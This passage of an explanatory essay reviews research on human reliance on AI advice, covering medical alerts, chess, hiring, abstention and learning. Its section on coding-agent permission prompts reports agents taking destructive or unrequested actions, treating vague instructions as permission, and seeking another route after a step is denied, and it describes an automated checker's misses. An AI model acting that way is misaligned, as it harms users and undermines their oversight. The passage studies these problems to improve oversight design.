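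Newer evidence on alerts is plentiful but often weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only 2 of 13 randomised trials had hidden the group assignments from the people enrolling participants. Of 56 studies that compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced alerts, 12 allowed for seasonal changes. Without that adjustment, a hospital that introduces an alert in spring might credit it with a drop in prescriptions that happens every year when winter ends.

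Frequent alerts are the other difficulty, because clinicians who see many trivial ones may start to dismiss the important ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue. This concern motivated a study at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined a system that made doctors enter a password to override a warning. A password slows down a doctor who would otherwise click by habit, but it doesn't help her see which warnings matter, and it delays doctors who have a good reason to override just as much as those who don't.

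Hospitals also want to know why clinicians override recommendations, since the reasons could reveal faults in the software. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal for collecting such reasons, argues that even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation is intolerable in a clinic that handles dozens an hour. At 40 recommendations an hour, the forms would take up nearly seven minutes of every hour. The paper recommends responses of one or two clicks, with separate buttons to accept, modify or reject the advice.

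Asking for reasons only when people override the AI also steers them toward agreeing, since agreeing lets them avoid the request. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with an AI, a confirmation step reduced some overrides by 2 to 3 percentage points. The clinicians were computer programs, so the figure reflects the simulation's assumptions and isn't evidence about people. A more even-handed design asks for a reason either way, as in the experiment in *Think Before You Accept* (2026), where students had to justify accepting or rejecting each AI writing suggestion. In a busy clinic this would mean even more typing, so it suits infrequent, important decisions.

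### Agents that ask permission

The same problem arises on people's own computers with AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. An agent proposes an action, and the user approves or denies it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. This default is cautious in principle because nothing happens until the user agrees, but approving a request takes one keystroke and lets the work continue, while denying it stalls the work.

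Reading each request carefully also takes time. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read, a user will spend about five and a half hours reading for each dangerous request found. That time is well spent if the request would have deleted a customer database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file. Yet the prompts for both may look much the same. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action.

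Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The plan rejections show that users are willing to say no. But a plan is more open to disagreement than a single routine command, so the gap between the two rates doesn't prove that people stop reading the prompts. Like a low override rate in a bank, the 97% acceptance rate could be due to inattention or to harmless requests.

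A better test is to plant an error. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and told them only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, though testers who got through many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

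The company also ran the same commands through an automated checker, an AI model that blocks actions it classifies as risky. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | The tester blocked the command | The tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| The checker allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The checker stopped 937 commands, or 89%. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have raised the total only to 943, so human review added almost nothing to the automated check for this task and these people.

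The testers, however, worked in an artificial environment with no code or data of their own to lose. A developer protecting her company's servers might read prompts more carefully, or less carefully if she had already clicked through thousands of them that month. Anthropic designed the study and had a commercial interest in the answer, because fewer interruptions make its product more useful.

### Changing the default for agents

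Anthropic released this automated approval as "auto mode", first as a preview in March 2026 and then to all Claude Code users in July. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Routine actions now go ahead without a prompt. If the checker blocks an action, Claude tries another approach or asks the user, so the prompts that remain are more likely to deserve attention. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the tool returns to manual approval.

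Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In many of the misses, the checker identified the action as destructive but treated a vague instruction, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as permission for it.

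In the same article, Anthropic calls the switch "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems. A single default that helps people who approve actions out of habit may hurt careful reviewers, unless they notice the change and reverse it.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

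Users' choice of mode is equally hard to interpret as a sign of trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a gradual move towards automatic approval as users gain experience, which suggests growing trust in the agent. It adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may just have been changing the setting to suit a preference they already had. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave reasons other than trust, saying they clicked through familiar prompts and skipped review when a deadline was close. Auto mode is now the default for many users, so its popularity will be even weaker evidence of what they think of it.

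Some users write their own rules about what an agent may do without asking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested such rules in an experiment where one group set them before supervising an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, while others approved every action or left most of them to the assistant. Rules let people decide once, while fresh, instead of dozens of times while busy, but people can also use them to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Claude Code ignores the broadest rules in auto mode.

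Even an attentive user can miss a danger that arises only from several requests together. An agent might ask to open a list of customers, then to copy it into a report, and then to send the report to an outside address. Each request could look reasonable to someone who has forgotten the one before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a prompt that links the pending action to earlier ones and shows what they would accomplish together. Denying one step may still not stop the agent, since agents often look for another route to the same goal. To keep the customer list inside the company, the user has to refuse the goal itself, which she can't do when the prompt offers only "allow" or "deny" for the next command.

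## What the tool says, and when it says nothing

A prompt that offers only "allow" or "deny" leaves the user to work out why an action might be dangerous. Designers decide how much of this the tool explains. The bank could build at least five different screens for the bakery's file, all using the same model.

| Form of support | What the officer sees besides the file | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
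| Named action | "Refuse" | Decide whether to follow the advice |
| Named action with an explanation | "Refuse, because sales fell in the second year" | Check the reason and decide whether it justifies a refusal |
| Alert | "Look closely at this file" | Find the problem and decide what to do about it |
| Evidence without a verdict | The bakery's sales beside those of similar shops | Weigh the evidence and decide |
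| Silence | Nothing | Everything |

The screens near the top save her the most work. But she may need to do some of that work to catch the model's mistakes or prepare for the decisions that follow.

### Alerts and named moves in chess

Chess is convenient for comparing alerts with named actions because computers play it far better than people and researchers can score every move. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe such a chess experiment in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*. Their article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, summarises their research paper *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025).

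About 300 players, including 36 with master titles, from 55 countries played full games. In some games, the tool showed the best move at some critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as important but did not show a move. Participants also played games without help.

Naming a move helped players most on that move, but over the next few moves they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Alerts improved the marked move less, but players thought harder about it and also played the following moves better. Both kinds of help were better than none.

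Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after a named move the "uncharted waters" effect. They think seeing the move interrupted players' thinking, so players put in less effort and were unprepared for what came next. One player admitted to getting lazy and trusting the moves without calculating. Another possible reason is that the computer's best move may lead to a position the player would never have chosen and doesn't understand, which would also explain the slower play. A designer would need to know which explanation is right, because making players think before they see the move might prevent laziness but would not make a strange position easier to play.

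Alerts gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of named moves, and gave weaker players less. A strong player who knows there is something to find can often find it. Similarly, an alert on the bakery's file might be enough for an experienced loan officer, but a new recruit might not find the issue in the accounts.

An alert is also a kind of advice. Nobody tells a player in an ordinary chess game that a position is critical, so part of the gain presumably came from knowing when to think. Players can then take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing important is happening, which leads to errors of omission if the tool misses something. The chess tool was extremely accurate, so the experiment measured a drawback of good advice, not over-reliance. It also covered single games, whereas *Research platform overview* describes a twelve-week course that tested how alerts and named moves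 affect learning.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

Designers often add explanations to help people notice when the AI's advice is wrong, but the results are frequently disappointing. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, for example, highlighting words in hotel reviews did not help people resist the AI's mistakes.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the advice easier than solving the problem oneself. If checking takes as much effort as solving, people may reasonably accept the advice without doing either.

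A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Let *w* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* the cost of following wrong advice, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always reveals a mistake and lets the person avoid its cost, checking is worthwhile when:

*w* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that 10% of the model's recommendations are wrong and that each mistake causes the loan officer 30 minutes of extra work later. She should then spend up to three minutes checking each recommendation. Judging the file from scratch takes 20 minutes, so without an explanation she accepts the advice. If the tool points to an unpaid tax bill on page 12 of the bakery's accounts, she can check that in a minute, so she does. If it describes the bakery's cash flow as weak for a business of its type, she would need most of the 20 minutes to verify that, so she accepts the advice, perhaps with more confidence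 than if she had no explanation.

The calculation also shows why a bank might want more checking than its officers do. The officer counts her own 30 minutes, but the bank and the bakery lose much more from a wrong refusal.

### Evidence one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) partly tested this idea in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI was wrong on half of them. For each claim, participants saw a verdict of true or false with a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

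The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One saw the verdict and the score with no explanation. Another saw reasons for the verdict, drawn from the documents. The third saw reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt, including passages where the documents conflicted.

| | Used the verdict when the AI was right | Used the verdict when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
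| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People were much more likely to follow the AI's verdict when it was right than when it was wrong, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. If explanations had made checking easier, people who saw them should have caught more of the AI's mistakes.

Checking the evidence may already have been easy for everyone, so an explanation could save little effort. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to sources. In their own study, the documents were part of the screen, and 64% of participants opened both of them for every claim. Explanations may also have led people to read less. People opened all the documents 83% of the time in the group without explanations, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with them. Some people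 may therefore have used the explanation in place of the evidence rather than as a guide to it, and the explanations always supported the AI's verdict, even when it was wrong.

This fits the cost account but doesn't confirm it. A proper test would also need a group that couldn't easily reach the evidence. Every participant could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself reduced over-reliance, although Warren and colleagues credit it with helping people assess the AI. They chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. "Do more research" was also an unusually easy way to reject advice, since nobody had to do the research.

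The trial runs suggest that people may pay little attention to an AI's advice when the tool also offers good evidence and they have time to read it. The researchers at first asked people to judge for themselves whether each claim was true, with no time limit. People concentrated on the documents and often ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. To direct attention back to the AI, the researchers changed the question and allowed five minutes per claim. A designer whose goal was good decisions might have kept the first version.

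Tools that show evidence without a verdict also have weaknesses. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess which were reliable. Some gave more credit to documents with statistics, though unreliable documents can include statistics too.

### When the AI declines to advise

A designer can also make a tool withhold advice on some cases, for instance when the model's confidence is low. Researchers call this AI abstention. It should raise the average quality of the remaining advice, but that helps little if people respond by ignoring the advice the tool does give.

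*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each question had two good options and several poor ones. Participants answered, saw the AI's message, and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right. The analysis covered 455 people.

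One group received AI advice on every question. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, but it actually showed "No advice available" on two of questions 3 to 6, chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two questions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| | The AI always advised | The AI sometimes abstained |
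|---|---|---|
| The 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| The other 340 people | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to accept the remaining advice. Acceptance fell slightly among everyone else, which could be due to chance, but the difference in how the two groups responded probably was not. People's opinion of their own skill predicted their response to abstention, while how well they did before seeing advice did not.

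Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in advice more than it increased their interest. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted the AI's correction 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among experts whose AI sometimes abstained, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 answers.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice tires people who are confident in their own judgment, because they have to reconcile it with their own view every time. Self-rated experts reported a lower mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. But the researchers estimate that the lower burden accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance. They also measured the burden after people had made their decisions, so these ratings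 are weak evidence about what caused the increase.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because, in cases where the tool gave one group no advice, it recommended the second good option to the other group, even to experts who had already chosen the first. Those experts may have tired of pointless advice, not of advice in general. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people who encountered more disagreement became less receptive, but they had few experts to check this with. If pointless advice was the problem, a designer could remove it and still have the tool give useful advice in other cases.

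All of the AI's advice was right, so accepting it could only improve an answer or replace one good option with another. With a less accurate AI, greater acceptance might also mean more over-reliance. The AI's silences were random, so people could learn nothing about the question from them, as they could with a real tool. A loan officer who knows that the model abstains when its confidence is low can spend longer on those files, but one who takes silence to mean "no problem found" may spend less.

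### Advice for someone who may not follow it

Designers usually calculate which decision would be best and have the tool recommend it. This works if people always follow the advice. If they follow it only sometimes, that decision may be the wrong one to recommend, particularly when one step depends on the next.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who makes a series of linked decisions. She already has a usual way of deciding, and the tool recommends another. The adherence level, θ, measures how far she follows the tool instead of her old practice:

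*what she does* = θ × *what the tool recommends* + (1 − θ) × *what she did before*

In the simplest version, the user follows each recommendation with probability θ. The designer's task is to find the recommendations that give the best results for the user's actual θ, rather than assuming that the user always follows them (θ = 1).

Suppose the bank's model could recommend either of two plans for the bakery. In the staged plan, the bank lends money for an extension now and for a large oven in six months, and it earns $10,000 if the officer follows both steps. But she usually refuses new loans to anyone who still owes money. If she refuses the second loan, the bakery has an extension but no oven, and the bank loses $6,000. In the simple plan, the bank lends money for a small oven now and earns $5,000. If she refuses the bakery at the start, as she would have done before the bank had the tool,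 the bank earns nothing.

The staged plan earns θ × (θ × $10,000 − (1 − θ) × $6,000) on average, and the simple plan earns θ × $5,000.

| Chance that she follows each recommendation | Average result of recommending the staged plan | Average result of recommending the simple plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 90% | $7,560 | $4,500 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| 30% | −$360 | $1,500 |

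The model should recommend the staged plan only if she follows at least 69% of its recommendations. If she follows fewer than 37.5%, recommending the staged plan is worse than having no tool. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that in some problems even rare departures from the advice can make the results far worse than both the algorithm's own decisions and the old practice. They also show how to calculate recommendations that account for how often people follow them and are never worse, on average, than the old practice.

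*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) applies a similar idea to chess. Its method accounts for how people are likely to continue after the recommended move, rather than assuming perfect play. That might avoid some of the problems that followed named moves in Poulidis and colleagues' experiment. The paper supports the method with theory and simulations, but its experiment with people had only 20 players.

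Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended box sizes and workers sometimes chose others. Changing the recommendations that workers were likely to override reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

The basic model assumes that a person is equally likely to ignore good and bad advice. This is a strong assumption, since the main reason for letting the officer override the tool is that she may know when it is wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the model to let adherence vary by situation, but the designer then has to find out how it varies.

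### A hiring game with five versions of the advice

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess, who also developed the model of blame and decision thresholds, tested advice for people who know when to ignore it. They had 1,083 people make hiring decisions about 25 imaginary applicants, each either good or bad. Participants could see which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Each participant could earn a $2 bonus for deciding correctly on one randomly chosen applicant.

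The published percentages imply the following pool. Each personality type had five applicants.

| Personality type | Two engineering applicants | Two sales applicants | One communications applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | Bad |
| B and C | Good | Good | Bad |
| D | Good | Good | Good |
| E | Good | Bad | Good |

Someone who knew only the roles or only the personality types could get 19 of the 25 decisions right (76%). The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four algorithms or to no advice. They gave everyone a chart of the whole pool, and those with an algorithm also saw exactly what it recommended for each type.

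| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Right decisions by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
| Triage | Reject | No advice | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Reject | No advice | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm recommends whatever is right for most applicants of a given type, so it recommends hiring type E, where three of the five are good. But two of those three are engineers, and participants can already see that engineers are always good. The complementary algorithm leaves out engineers. Only one of the other three type E applicants is good, so it recommends rejecting type E.

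Following every recommendation would have produced 18 correct decisions out of 25 with the complementary algorithm and 19 with the predictive one. Yet participants did better with the complementary algorithm, by more than 5 percentage points, because they overrode it for many of the engineers and followed it where they were unsure. They rejected 25.6% of its recommendations, compared with 19.7% of the predictive algorithm's. A company that chose between the two on accuracy alone, or on how rarely managers overrode them, would have picked the predictive algorithm, even though people made better decisions with the other.

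The two triage algorithms give no recommendation when a sensible person who knows the role would decide better alone. Complementary triage was the best of the four in theory, since an ideal user would make only one mistake in 25 decisions, but in practice it did no better than the simpler complementary algorithm. Withholding advice works only if people then use what they know, and participants without advice got 69.5% of decisions right when they could have got 76% right from the roles alone.

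People also have to understand the advice. Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 376 gave a wrong answer to a question about how it worked. The differences between the algorithms were clearer among those who answered every question correctly. A real manager would find the advice harder to understand, because nobody gives her a chart of the applicant pool or reminds her at each decision what information the algorithm lacks.

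### Designing such advice from records

The designer of the hiring game knew what participants knew. A bank rarely has a full list of what its officers know, so McLaughlin and Spiess also propose a method that starts from the mistakes people make without advice. When rejecting a good applicant is as serious a mistake as hiring a bad one, the cautious version of the method recommends hiring a personality type if most applicants of that type whom people rejected were good. It recommends rejecting the type if most of those whom people hired were bad, and otherwise gives no advice.

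In the group without advice, every type D applicant whom participants rejected was good, so the tool should recommend hiring type D. Of the type A applicants they hired, 43% were bad. The cautious version gives no advice on type A because this is less than half, and people may be as likely to follow advice when they would have been right without it as when they would have been wrong.

A designer who expects people to choose better than that can recommend more. To get the complementary algorithm, which did best in the experiment, she would have to assume that people are roughly four times as likely to follow advice when it corrects a mistake as when it creates one. She can't check this assumption from records of unaided decisions. For real applicants, she would also face the selective labels problem.

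A designer could try several algorithms at random and choose, for each personality type, the recommendation that led to the best decisions. In the hiring game, this procedure selects the triage algorithm, whose users were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the complementary one. If people's response to each recommendation didn't depend on what the tool recommended for other types, combining the best recommendations should have done at least as well as any single algorithm. Chance aside, the result suggests that their response did depend on the other recommendations. "Hire" means more from a tool that recommends it for two types than from one that recommends it for four. The designer therefore has to test the whole set of recommendations together.

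### Choosing the form of support for each case

Alerts suited strong chess players better than weak ones, and abstention affected self-rated experts differently from other people. This suggests varying the support by person and by case. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, built a tool that does this.

Participants chose exercises for fictitious patients with different health needs and goals. The tool used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. The program had three things to work with:

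- The *state* described the current situation. It included how certain the AI was, an estimate of what the person knew about this kind of case, and the person's need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking.
- The *action* was one of four forms of support. They included a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and advice on request. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, adds that the tool could also withhold an answer.
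- The *reward* was a right decision on the current case, a right answer on later questions without AI help, or a combination of the two.

The method, Q-learning, estimates the value of each form of support in each state:

*value* = *expected reward now* + γ × *expected value of the best choice in the next state*

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The second term matters most for learning. An explanation alone might lead to a mistake on this patient but teach the person something that helps with the next five patients. A program that optimized only the current decision would never choose it.

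The researchers had 142 people make decisions while the tool picked the form of support at random. They then calculated the policies from records of these decisions, which is why the method is called "offline". A hospital could inspect such a policy before using it, whereas a program that learned during use would have to try bad choices on real cases.

The records also showed that people high in need for cognition were more than twice as likely to ask for advice as people low in need for cognition, who seldom asked. A tool that gives advice only on request may therefore give the least help to people who are already less inclined to think a case through.

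Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies in two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. In both, people made more accurate decisions with the accuracy policy than with any other form of support, including constant recommendations with explanations, explanations alone, random support, and the learning policy. In some cases, people with the accuracy policy outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone.

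The comparison with random support shows that variety alone did not produce the gain. It is less clear how much the tool gained from information about the person. A much simpler rule, such as hiding the recommendation whenever the AI's confidence is low, might achieve part of the same improvement without a personality questionnaire. The policies also came from one task, and a bank would need records of its own officers working with each form of support before it could train a similar tool.

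The results for learning were weaker. Only people low in need for cognition learned more with the policy for learning than with the policy for accuracy, and only in the first experiment. Buçinca and colleagues point out that the program could choose only from the forms of support they gave it. They knew of only one form that earlier research had shown to help people learn, an explanation without a recommendation, and that evidence came from a single study.

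## Learning a skill while AI help is available

A loan officer gets better at judging files by judging them, so a tool that does part of the judging may reduce how much she learns. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found early evidence that this depends on what the tool shows. Participants learned more from an AI's explanations when the AI left out its recommendation and they had to decide for themselves. Researchers measure learning with an unaided test, which people take without AI help.

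### Why practice scores can mislead

Suppose two trainees each practise on 100 old loan files. One works alone and gets 60 right. The other can look up an AI model's answer and gets 80 right, but that score reflects both her work and the model's. When she looks up an answer first, she has little reason to search the accounts for a problem and makes no mistake of her own that feedback could correct, so she learns less. If the bank then takes the model away, she may do worse than the trainee who worked alone.

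*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found this reversal in high-school mathematics. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the experiment included roughly 1,000 students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved performance during practice by 48%, but students who had that access then did 17% worse than the control group on an exam without AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that these students felt they had learned as much as their classmates.

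Help is not always harmful. A trainee who can't make sense of a cash-flow statement may learn nothing from studying it alone for an hour. Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma", which *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) describes as a core challenge in their field. They also distinguish "executive" help, which mainly gets the task done, from other kinds. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) notes that executive help is associated with poorer learning afterwards. It also cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which asking learners to explain their own reasoning produced moderate gains.

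### Twelve weeks of chess

Most experiments on this question last less than an hour. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025) report a twelve-week experiment in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*. The participants were 216 chess club members, all with at least a year of training and about half of them 18 or younger (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). The researchers paid each participant $10 plus a bonus of up to $150.

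All the players trained on the same app alongside their usual coaching. They played against a chess engine set to their level, and the app alerted them when a position contained an important opportunity, without showing the move. After they moved, the app either confirmed that they had found the best move or revealed it and explained why it mattered. The researchers also gave some players, chosen at random, a button that showed the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation whenever they pressed it.

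Over the twelve weeks, players with only the alerts improved by 64%, while players who also had the button improved by 30%. The gap remained in tests weeks after the course ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article by one of the researchers, says that players who had the button did better in training games until the alerts-only group caught up. Their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last, or one every three to four moves.

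In a single game, pressing the button would count as appropriate reliance because it showed the best move. The drawback appeared only when players had to find moves themselves, so a test that measured over-reliance one decision at a time would have missed it.

Unlike the mathematics students, the chess players knew that having the button harmed their learning. One told the researchers that using it wouldn't help in later games against people. When asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the button group chose training with no tips, the most common answer. The button still harmed the learning of keener players, who had spent more hours a week on chess before the course, but it harmed them less than others. More skilled players were not harmed any less than less skilled ones.

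*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) offers an explanation for why people might want to remove an option they could simply ignore. It models a junior researcher who can choose a short project with an immediate reward or a longer one with a larger reward later. In the model, AI makes success more likely for someone with little skill but prevents learning by doing. If the immediate reward is tempting and self-control takes effort, the researcher can be worse off for having AI available even if she never uses it. Under some conditions, however, the model predicts that AI leads people to acquire more skill.

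Both groups in the chess course improved, and both learned more than club members who did not take part. The comparison with those members is weaker, because they may have been less keen to improve, but it suggests that training with the button was better than no extra training.

### Did both groups get the same amount of help?

PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help*, a news report on the chess course, says that both groups had access to the same total amount of AI help and differed only in when they could use it. If that were true, the experiment would isolate the effect of letting learners choose when to get help.

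The researchers' page *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, however, states that both groups received the same automatic alerts and feedback, and that one group also had the button. The article in INSEAD Knowledge calls the button the only difference between the groups. Players with the button therefore had the same help as the others, plus as many revealed moves as they asked for.

The button let players decide when to get help, but it also increased the amount of help and gave them solutions before they moved, which the alerts never did. The experiment gives good evidence that adding an answer button to this course reduced learning. It can't show that control over help is harmful in itself, because nobody in the alerts-only group received the same solutions without asking for them.

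Another group could help separate these explanations. The researchers could pair each player who has the button with one who doesn't, and automatically show the second player the same number of solutions at similar points in the game. If both learned equally little, seeing the solutions would explain the poor learning. If the player with the button learned less, choosing when to get help would itself seem to impair learning. A further group could have a button that gave only hints, so that players still chose when to get help but never saw solutions.

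Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it had reduced their sense of accomplishment. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut a gain of 64% to about 49%. The actual gain was 30%, so these players must also have learned less from each game, by a little under 40%. This is a rough estimate, since improvement is unlikely to be exactly proportional to practice, but fewer games probably explain only part of the gap.

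The researchers also found that the losses in learning came from requests in challenging positions where the player could have found the move with some effort. Asking for a move in a very easy or very hard position made little difference. This fits the idea that seeing the solution replaced a useful attempt to find it. But players chose when to ask, so those who asked in these challenging positions may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their learning.

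Two studies of people solving logic problems with on-demand AI also suggest that the amount of help matters. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, found that heavy users learned less than comparable people, while light users did about as well as matched people who used no AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people took tests without AI before and after practice, and weaker learning was associated with help that displaced their own reasoning. If a few requests do little damage, a bank might be able to limit the number of answers trainees can request per session instead of removing the answer button.

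### Students who had to read first

Knowledge at Wharton's suggestions based on the chess course include limits of this kind and a delay of perhaps 30 seconds before a hint appears. The chess researchers tested neither idea. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested a longer delay in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, and the result went against what they expected.

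In a Berlin laboratory, 334 students spent 25 minutes studying seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, a second could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read alone for ten minutes before the tutor became available. Everyone then answered 25 questions without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

Students who had the tutor throughout did best, scoring 8.6% (0.34 standard deviations) higher than students with only the text. Students who had to read before using the tutor scored 3.4% higher than those with only the text, which could be due to chance. The researchers had registered a prediction that students who read first would learn more. Reading first resembles a judge-first order, in which people have to think before they see advice.

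The gap between the two tutor groups was 0.21 standard deviations. The paper's summary describes the gap as significant, but the *p*-value was 0.066, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. By a rough calculation from that *p*-value, the true harm from the delay could be between about zero and 0.4 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the delay had no sizeable benefit, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

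It also has the same problem as the chess course, because the delay changed both the timing and the amount of help. Students who had to wait got 15 minutes with the tutor, while the others got 25. Fischer and colleagues favour timing as the explanation. Students who had waited sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, whereas the others started slowly and asked more as they read on. The burst may have interrupted their reading. But ten fewer minutes with a useful tutor could also explain the lower scores.

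More access to AI help was associated with more learning in the tutor study but less in the chess study. One likely reason is that the chess button supplied the move that players were practising to find. The tutor could explain a passage about economics, but the study session had no exercises for it to complete, and students still had to understand the passage to answer the questions later. Time may also have mattered, since the chess players' requests more than doubled over twelve weeks, and a supervised 25-minute session gives such a habit little time to form.

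The tutor most helped students who knew less at the start and reported that they seldom procrastinated or looked for distractions. Similarly, in the chess study, the button did less harm to keener players. An organisation that tests a tutor on volunteers may therefore overestimate how much it would help everyone else.

### What happens when the AI disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also try less hard once they lose the help. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In each experiment, half or slightly more practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the rest practised without it. The researchers had given the AI the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants who had it could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning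 and gave everyone the same three problems, any of which people could skip.

| Experiment | Solved after practice with AI | Solved after practice alone | Skipped after practice with AI | Skipped after practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

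The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people with AI could pass this check by copying answers. The researchers kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the other, so more people with weak skills probably remained in the AI group.

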